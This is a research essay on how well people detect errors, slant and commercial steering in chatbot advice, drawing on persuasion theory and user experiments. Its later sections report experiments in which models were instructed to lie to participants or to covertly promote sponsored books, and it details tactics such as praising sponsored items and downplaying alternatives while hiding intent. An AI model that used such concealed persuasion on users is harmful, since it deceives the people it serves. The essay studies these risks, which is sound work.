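Suppose the sponsored product is a heat pump, and add a boiler manufacturer's chatbot as a rival. The rival also has information on which homes the pump suits, and its owner profits whenever a user decides against the pump. Of the 60 users advised to buy the pump, 30 have unsuitable homes. The rival can show each of them a fact they can check, such as a requirement in the pump's own manual that their house does not meet. It has no such fact for the other 30. Users can therefore buy the pump unless the rival shows them such a fact. Sales fall to the 30 homes that the pump suits, and all 100 users decide correctly.

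The rival helps trusting users too. If the first adviser recommended the pump to everyone, the rival could show a fact to each of the 70 people with unsuitable homes. They could act on that fact without knowing anything about the first adviser's policy.

This works only if users can check the fact. A rival that could only assert "this pump is wrong for you" would say so to all 60 users, because its owner gains from every lost sale. Hearing the objection would therefore leave the chance that the pump suits them at 50%.

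Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between parties with verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a rival may be unnecessary if the listener thinks strategically and knows what information matters and what each party wants. Such a listener can treat silence as bad news, and infer that a heat pump is probably noisy if the seller doesn't mention noise. Competition can make up for a listener's lack of knowledge or sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to serve the parties' own welfare. In other cases, such listeners need both a rival and a good deal of scepticism.

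*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extends this work and finds that advisers with completely opposed interests reveal everything. The heat-pump example shows why. If users with unsuitable homes are still buying, the rival gains by telling them more, and if users with suitable homes are holding back, the first adviser gains by telling them more. The final 2017 version gives a condition under which competing advisers, whatever their interests, reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Each adviser must be able to add any further information on its own, regardless of what the others disclose. A rival that knows about heat pumps in general but nothing about the homeowner's house would not meet this condition.

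A laboratory experiment with the same title, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), partly supports the theory. Two advisers together revealed more than one did, and listeners earned more, but the advisers still did not reveal everything.

A rival adds nothing if it has the same interest as the first adviser, as two chatbots with one sponsor would. Rivals whose interests are only partly opposed may both leave out the same fact. A boiler manufacturer and a heat-pump installer will point out the weaknesses of each other's products, but neither gains by telling the homeowner that a cheap repair would keep the old boiler going for years. A second chatbot also can't correct a mistake that it shares with the first.

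Extra advisers can even leave the listener worse off. This can happen when advisers lose something by disclosing verifiable information, because each may disclose less when others are disclosing too (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*).

### Where chatbots break the assumptions

The assumption that users know the adviser's policy fits chatbots worst. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion also covers only models in which people understand the speaker's strategy. Chatbot users normally can't see the system prompt. They also can't infer the policy from a conversation, because a policy is a pattern across many users and each person sees only their own reply. The homeowner can't tell whether the chatbot recommends a heat pump to 30,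 60 or 100 of every 100 people who ask. An audit could estimate the number by asking on behalf of many different households.

The example also gives users a known starting point of 30%. A homeowner who is new to heat pumps has no such figure and may get one from the same chatbot that makes the recommendation.

Erlei tested what happens when customers learn an adviser's aims. Human experts in a market could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Their two most popular choices were self-interest and efficiency, roughly the largest combined gain for expert and customer. When customers could see the objective, experts who chose one that included other people's gains won most of the business, and the market became much more efficient. That improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden. Customers in the experiment could rely on what they were shown, but Erlei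 notes that real companies' disclosures might not be credible without regulation.

Having to compete for users could also lead developers to offer chatbots that protect people who never read a second answer. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults medical chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Each chatbot's goal combines the patient's health with a bonus for prescribing its sponsor's drug. With two companies and two drugs, the average of the two goals is the patient's health plus half a bonus, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel out.

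Collina and colleagues prove that when the user's goal is close to some weighted average of the chatbots' goals, competition among the chatbots can serve the user about as well as one chatbot that fully shares the user's goal. The drug example meets this condition only if all the relevant companies take part. Even then, a treatment that makes none of them money, such as rest, would get too little support.

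In one version of the model, the user tests every chatbot and then uses only the one that gives the best results on average, so developers must serve the user well to be chosen. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds a similar effect in markets where developers tailor their chatbots to each user, because they must reveal full information to win that user.

But to pick the best chatbot, users must know how good each one's advice is, and with a credence good they may never find out. The homeowner could easily choose the chatbot with the clearest and most confident answers, and developers would then compete on those qualities instead.

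## Experiments on noticing errors and one-sidedness in a single answer

Formal models show what a self-interested adviser could hide, but not how much real readers notice. To find out, researchers have shown people a single answer with a known fault and asked them to judge it. These experiments generally have no group that also sees a rival answer, so they can show how often people miss a fault, but not how many more faults a rival answer would have helped them catch.

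A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reader who calls every answer faulty will have a perfect detection rate. Good experiments therefore also include sound answers and count how often people object to them.

### Planted errors and missing viewpoints

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* reports one of the earlier experiments, run in autumn 2023. The researchers prepared answers to twenty questions and planted the faults by hand. The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. Each worker read ten questions, each with one answer, and rated every answer on four-point scales.

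In the part on factual errors, 96 workers rated a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. One question came from someone who liked hiking and Malbec wine and wanted to combine the two. The correct answer suggested Mendoza in Argentina, and the incorrect one suggested Penedès in Spain, where winemakers don't produce Malbec. Some answers included a link. The links under incorrect answers did not support those answers, and workers were free to open the links to check.

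The errors made little or no difference to how correct the workers thought the answers were. The paper's text reports no significant effect, but its results list a p-value of 0.014 for this comparison, which would normally count as significant. Workers' confidence in an answer did not depend measurably on whether it was correct (p = 0.24) or on its source (p = 0.76), including whether the link was missing or useless.

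Careless reading doesn't explain this well. Workers had to pick the right summary of each answer, and the researchers rejected anyone who failed more than three times in ten. Most workers said they knew little about the topics, yet they mostly gave marks of 3 or 4 out of 4. Those who said they knew a topic were not measurably better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The difference was clearer for some questions than for others, so the result is an average over errors that varied in how easy they were to spot.

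Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend much on which chatbots were current in 2023, but it could depend on how wary people have become since then. The researchers also chose isolated errors that they considered easy to detect, and they expected errors in real conversations to be harder to detect.

The 27 people in the part on viewpoints came from the same workers' website. The questions were on broad or disputed subjects, such as the labelling of genetically modified food and the US reaction to the Black Lives Matter movement. For a question about how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy, one version of the answer covered both the damage to his reputation and its partial recovery. A second version described the damage and briefly mentioned his creation of the Environmental Protection Agency, and a third covered only the damage.

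This time the workers' ratings of diversity and balance differed between the versions, with small to medium effects, and they were less satisfied with the one-sided answers. This is evidence against the strong claim that people cannot notice slant when they read a single answer.

The slant was easier to see than it would be at home, though. The form asked workers directly whether the answer was balanced, which few people ask themselves when they look something up. Each worker also read ten answers, some balanced and some not, which gave them a rough standard of comparison. And the topics were mostly public controversies. Anyone who has heard of the argument over food labelling expects two sides, much as Hsee's students could judge a CD player on its own once they knew the normal range of distortion. The homeowner with the failing boiler has no such expectation about hybrid systems or government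 grants.

The experiment also leaves it unclear how subtle a slant the workers could detect. The analysis found an effect of leaving viewpoints out, but no separate effect of giving them unequal space. The two faults are hard to separate because the researchers had no version that was balanced but covered only one viewpoint. The workers may have noticed only when a whole side was missing. If so, an energy supplier promoting its own tariff could avoid detection by mentioning competitors briefly.

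### Missing steps in an argument

Many chatbots display a chain of reasoning, the steps that supposedly led to the answer, and readers can in principle inspect it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do so.

Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for faults, then left some of it unchanged and planted a single type of error in the rest: a contradiction, an invented detail, or the omission of a step that the argument needs. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

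People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Compared with that false-alarm rate, the reporting rate was about 24 percentage points higher for omissions and more than 50 points higher for the other two errors.

Unlike a contradiction or an invention, an omission leaves nothing on the page for the reader to find. Some participants may also have filled in the missing step without thinking, because it seemed too obvious to state. Park and colleagues accept that this could have lowered the detection rate.

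This result differs from the Watergate one, where people noticed that something was missing. The reason is probably that when an answer about a controversy gives only one side, readers know there is another, even if they don't know what it says. An argument with a missing premise can still read smoothly from beginning to end, and so could an answer that compares boilers and heat pumps fairly but doesn't mention a grant.

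People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning, averaging 4.1 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale. People who noticed the error averaged 3.3. Trust in the system followed the same pattern. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for either of the other two types of error.

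These figures don't show whether people who already agreed with a verdict read the reasoning less critically, or whether people who found a flaw stopped agreeing. The experiment also used moral judgements about pictures, which have no answer to look up. People might find it easier to spot a missing step in a calculation of heating costs.

AI models had the same weakness. Park and colleagues gave the task to six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught between 70% and 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. A reader who looks harder for gaps would probably face the same trade-off. Omissions were also the most common error in the six models' own reasoning.

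### Explanations that persuade

Marchal and colleagues warned that even a sound-looking argument may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. People may still take the argument as a sign that the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how much such explanations help people who can't check the answer themselves.

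The problems came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school and knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

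The researchers divided people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of supporting text.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Good judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
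| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did barely better than a coin toss. They made good judgements 46.7% of the time on problems they said they couldn't solve, which is slightly worse than chance, and 80% of the time on problems where they said they knew the answer at once. The answer alone therefore gave people who didn't know the subject almost no help in judging it.

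The results from Palod and colleagues are slightly more favorable to ordinary explanations than their conclusion that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Seeing an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and had no effect on wrong ones. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% in the group that saw an argument for the answer.

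Only the arguments for and against made people more willing to accept right answers and also clearly less willing to accept wrong ones. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both sides. For the reasons Goldman gives, a debate written by a single system isn't evidence about who knows more. But an objection can still direct a reader to a particular line of the working, and these readers knew enough science to make some use of that.

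However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 46.9% and 58.0% could have arisen by chance. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 percentage points either way. The result is promising, but a larger experiment would need to confirm that seeing both sides helps.

The 50% error rate is also much higher than people would get from a good chatbot on everyday questions. The researchers chose it deliberately, because if nearly all the answers had been right, people who accepted everything would have looked like excellent judges.

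Participants were poor at telling which explanations had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, although DeepSeek V3 wrote that argument afterwards and had no part in reaching the answer. They found the full reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they did, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were right.

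### Citations that few people check

Citations look like stronger support than an explanation because they refer to something outside the chatbot. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (March 2024), Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. People saw no citations, one citation or five. Some people received relevant citations, while others received links taken at random from other participants' questions.

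The researchers found even the relevant links after the answer was written, by searching Google for the finished reply and attaching the top results. Gienapp and colleagues describe some commercial systems that also generate an answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards, so this part of the experiment is less artificial than it sounds.

People trusted replies with citations more than replies without them. The paper reports that this held even for random citations, although people trusted those less than relevant ones. One citation raised trust about as much as five did.

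Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them, or about 10%. Ding and colleagues counted it as checking when a participant moved the mouse over a citation's number, which showed the link's address. Participants who saw five citations were more likely to check than those who saw one.

People gave lower trust ratings to the replies they checked. The experiment can't show that checking lowered their trust, because participants chose when to check. The researchers expected instead that people checked because they already had doubts. One comparison does suggest that checking removes the trust gained from a random citation. Replies with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 on average, and replies with no citations scored 7.73, a difference small enough to be chance.

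Ding and colleagues measured trust, not whether participants noticed errors. They did not establish which replies were correct, so some of the extra trust may have gone to accurate answers. Their result also disagrees in part with the 2023 study, in which including a source made no measurable difference to confidence. Ding and colleagues collected about three times as many ratings, which would make a modest effect easier to find.

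### Confident and friendly wording

Readers of a single answer also respond to how it sounds. In the experiment with reasoning about social situations, Park and colleagues varied the wording as well as the errors. Some participants read hedged reasoning, with words like "might" and "perhaps", some read neutral reasoning, and others read confident reasoning, with words like "definitely" and "obvious". The share who reported an error was 50% with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

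The confident wording seems to have made people less critical of the reasoning, but it did not make them agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. A survey of how much people trust a chatbot would not detect an effect like this.

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, studied friendliness instead of confidence and also tested a remedy. Their experiment had 477 participants and was preregistered, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

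Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. According to the Penn State University news release *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), each person submitted one of several sample prompts and received incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The Russian newspaper report *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026) adds that the assistant, called Aida, followed a fixed script and that each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

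Some participants used a chatty version of Aida. It greeted them, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the conversation, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if someone were typing. Others used a plain version without these features. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the assistant and how credible they found its information.

People trusted the chatty version more, and Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, a common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The chatty style weakened that assumption, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. Liao and Sundar report that the style did not make Aida seem more objective or accurate, although accuracy was what mattered for a claim about cancer.

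The evidence for the effect of style is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The researchers assigned the style but only measured the assumption about machines, so other differences between people could account for part of the link between that assumption and trust. The ratings measure how credible people found the claims, not how many would have chosen ginger over chemotherapy. Yazan (2026) found a similar indirect effect, in which a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could search the web.

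### Offering people a way to check

As a remedy, Liao and Sundar tested a tool for checking the assistant's claims against evidence. One group had no tool, and another got only a reminder that they couldn't use to check anything. A third group had to click a button and check the information before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to do so. McVerry describes the reminder as a small icon warning that information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work.

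The reminder alone made almost no difference to trust. People who carried out the check found the information less credible and trusted the assistant less. When given the choice, 61 out of 122 people checked. In the citation experiment, people checked 10% of replies, but the two rates are not directly comparable because one counts people and the other counts replies. Of the people who saw citations in that experiment, 42% checked at least one of their ten replies.

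This experiment is more informative than the one on citations because the researchers required one group to check. When people check only by choice, those who do may already have had doubts. Here, prior doubts are less likely to explain the whole fall in trust.

But the check was useful partly because every claim it applied to was false. The experiment didn't include accurate health advice, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful, and the results can't show whether people would have kept trusting a correct answer after checking it.

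An optional tool cannot help people who skip it, as half did here, and those who most need it may be the least likely to use it. A homeowner who finds a reply about heat pumps friendly and convincing has no particular reason to press the button. A required check avoids that problem but removes much of the speed that makes a direct answer attractive.

Some designers hope to avoid the extra step by showing sources or the system's confidence next to the answer. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested both with gardening, mathematical and medical questions, using interviews with 8 people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. Displayed confidence affected people's trust, but they disagreed about what an AI system's confidence meant. They considered sources essential but worried about their quality and the effort of reading them. People were sceptical of medical answers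 whichever indicator was shown.

In the experiment, both kinds of indicator changed participants' first impressions of an answer, but the indicators no longer had any effect once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

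## Experiments on learning whether to trust a chatbot over repeated use

The experiments on detection mostly tested people on a system they had just started using. Regular users have had weeks or months to find out how often a chatbot is right, and Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice has. If people learn from a chatbot's track record, experience could make up for having no second answer to compare.

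Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) tested in four preregistered experiments whether people learn to judge a chatbot's trustworthiness through repeated use. People learned from experience only when they found out after each conversation whether the assistant had been right.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, participants had to say whether a full bath with a block of ice floating in it will overflow when the ice melts (it won't). In a trial run, students got only 47% of the answers right.

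Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in text conversations of up to five minutes. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a system prompt that specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

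The first experiment had 123 participants, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128 participants, who did not see it. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure of. The third experiment, with 420 participants, randomly assigned whether they saw the correct answer and used a harder test. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk people out of a right answer they were almost certain of.

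The table shows the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

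### What people learned from feedback

With feedback, people followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no measurable difference. The apparent preference in the last row for the assistant that was always wrong could easily be chance (p = .35).

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of error. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust slowly. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

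Every assistant in the third experiment was wrong in the last conversation, including the one with a perfect record. Of the people who had seen that assistant proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer because of what it said, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. People learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, but not how to recognise a wrong answer from a reliable source. Most users of a good chatbot are in the same position.

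Even an assistant with a bad record still influenced people. On questions they were unsure about, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 61%, when about 40% would have switched by chance. The same people rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7, so their stated trust was a poor guide to what they did. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. A homeowner who mistakes a steered answer for an honest error has less reason to be suspicious of the next one.

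Even without feedback, people noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they sided with it 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But people who had resisted the false claims were no more sceptical of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

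The design may have made this kind of learning harder than it is in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned how good an adviser was without seeing the correct answers, partly by noticing whether it agreed with things they were sure of. That method could not work in this experiment, because participants had confidently given the wrong answer to half of the first four questions.

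### Human advisers and bare hints

About half of the people in the third experiment saw only a message stating the assistant's answer, with no conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the last question, while conversations persuaded 42%. When people got feedback, a good record made the hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%). People may therefore have learned how reliable the assistant was without building any rapport with it.

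In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. This difference was present from the first conversation. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

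This is weak evidence that people prefer machines to human experts. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often on a subject they knew little about. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An expert, such as a heating engineer advising on boilers, would presumably do better.

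### When the truth is easier to argue

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, people have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues looked for this advantage in 677 conversations where an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record could not explain the result. The AI won 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

The advantage grew with people's initial confidence. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Nearly all of it came from people who already had the right answer and kept it. Unsure people, who are probably the most likely to ask a chatbot, were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. But confident people were often wrong too. 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect, although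 the questions were deliberately tricky. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable in a subject were not.

The advantage may not be solid. It appeared in conversations but not with bare hints, perhaps because questioning exposes a weak argument. When the researchers removed 12 conversations in which the AI had abandoned its assigned answer, the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained. The models may also simply have argued better for the answers they would have given anyway, which were usually the true ones. In that case, a model that had learned a falsehood in training might defend it as well as a true answer.

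### Small stakes and short exposure

The 67% and 21% figures each come from a group of only about 50 people, and everyone in the first three experiments was a psychology student at one US university. The questions were puzzles that few people care about. The assistant was instructed to persuade, while most chatbots that make a mistake have no such instruction. Participants had only five short conversations with it, all in one sitting.

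Longer-term evidence is limited. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, a 2025 survey of university students, found that frequent users trusted the chatbot more, but they may use it more because they trust it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how trust develops in everyday use.

Participants also earned nothing for being right, which may have made them careless. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how much such payment matters. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions on which their AI was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the time without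 AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with AI, the payments raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. People with the same payments and no AI got 33% right but were about half as confident. Paying participants in the study by Jones and colleagues would therefore probably have reduced their reliance on bad advice but not ended it. When the last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine does with a summary, people almost stopped declining to answer.

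Feedback may not fully solve the problem either. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and the option of asking an AI. In their first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Another experiment added payment and feedback on each problem, but a faulty AI still made people less accurate.

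### How far trust falls after an error

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tracked people's trust in a simulated AI over 60 answers, each shown with a confidence figure. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the result. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know the answers beforehand.

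Some participants saw ten normal answers, then five confidently wrong ones in a row. Afterwards they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers, and their bets had not recovered by the end. A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance, but three or more had a clear effect. Confident errors in one subject, mathematics or trivia, also lowered bets on the other, though by less than in the subject where the errors occurred.

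Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a weaker response. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool worked as often for them as in the demonstration, the value of the chance fell much further, from 45 cents to 35 and 25. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do worse.

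So people who see every error may still adjust too little, or stay cautious after a system has recovered. They can also rely on an AI too little when they know its record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time, but their own answers were correct only 49.8% of the time after they saw the AI's. They would probably have been correct more often if they had accepted every AI answer.

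### What the model knows and what the user sees

Users would need less experience to learn when to trust a chatbot if its wording showed how likely each answer was to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from three models, including GPT-3.5, and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to the answer, which users normally don't see.

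Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that their wording did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

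The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" on doubtful answers. But such phrases don't tell a reader what the right answer is, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right, and that overconfidence was greater on harder questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that newer ones were not always better at estimating their own accuracy. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with a typical confidence signal had to withhold about half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

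### Which everyday questions bring feedback

If chatbots can't reliably flag their own errors, users depend on later feedback to discover them. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real advice may arrive late, reflect many causes besides the advice, or never come. Everyday questions differ a good deal in whether, when and how clearly users learn that an answer was wrong.

| Question | When feedback comes | What the user can learn |
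|---|---|---|
| A recipe | The same evening | Whether the dish worked |
| A route | On arrival | How long it took, but not how long another road would have taken |
| A medical choice | Weeks or years later | Whether the patient recovered, which might have happened anyway |
| A claim about what a government policy achieved | Perhaps never | Little, because later sources may disagree as well |

Users can largely rely on experience instead of comparison to catch errors in recipes, but only partly in routes. Experience helps less with medical choices, which are often credence goods (their quality is hard to judge even afterwards), and least with political claims, where users may never get a result that settles the matter.

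Even quick feedback mostly reveals a chatbot's errors, rather than what it left out or whether it was steering the user. For example, a heating bill may match the price that an energy supplier's chatbot quoted without showing that a competitor was cheaper.

Feedback also has to come often. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 80%. The chance of five right answers in a row is 77% for the first and 33% for the second, so such a run is only weak evidence of which is more accurate. The chance of twenty in a row is 36% for the first and 1% for the second, so a run of that length is much stronger evidence. Someone who cooks every day could check twenty answers in a month.

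People may instead carry over what they learned from easier questions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who gets good recipes from a chatbot for a month could therefore put more trust in its account of a tax reform.

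## Experiments on commercial steering and who notices it

Users mostly have to notice steering during the conversation, because later feedback rarely reveals it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often people noticed steering by a chatbot that had secret instructions to promote certain books.

### Choosing a book from a chatbot with a sponsor

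In January and February 2026, researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 titles, priced at $7.40 on average, from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books anywhere else.

Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbot searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time in a swipeable row.

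Software picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and people who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. The five groups differed in how the system promoted these books.

| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
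|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first, with no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Showed them first, and the model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | As in chat persuasion, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
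| Concealed persuasion | As in chat persuasion, plus an instruction to hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that a chatbot instructed to persuade nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search, from 22.4% to 61.2%. But those two groups differed in both the interface and the instruction to persuade. The chat placement group used chat without that instruction, and its rate of sponsored choices was only 4.4 percentage points higher than the search group's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Adding the instruction to persuade raised the rate by another 34.4 points.

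The danger in this experiment therefore came from the operator's instructions to the chatbot. All five models steered people when given those instructions, and they did not differ significantly from one another. A chatbot without the instructions had no measurably greater commercial influence than a search page that also put sponsored books first.

### How the models persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues also examined the tactics in the 1,207 conversations where the model was trying to persuade. They defined eleven tactics and used three newer AI models to look for them, counting a tactic only when all three detected it.

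In the chat persuasion group, the models used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for the others, by 96 percentage points. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes more often, by 65 points. Plainly false claims were rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

The models added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them a flat, minimal description 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

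These two ways of playing down the alternatives had the strongest correlations with choosing a sponsored book. The correlations don't establish cause, because each model picked its own tactics during the conversation, and some conversations may have led to both more steering and more agreement. Praise for sponsored books was so common that the researchers could not measure its effect well.

Fact-checking would catch little of this steering, because it worked mostly through slant. For example, a chatbot selling heat pumps could spend a paragraph describing one favorably and say only that hybrid systems "can be complicated".

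The models that had to hide their intent toned these tactics down. Sponsored descriptions were only 29 words longer, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. People chose fewer sponsored books (40.7% instead of 61.2%), but still many more than in the chat placement group. An operator who wants to steer people therefore faces a trade-off, because some of the most effective tactics are also the easiest to notice.

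### What the detection score measures

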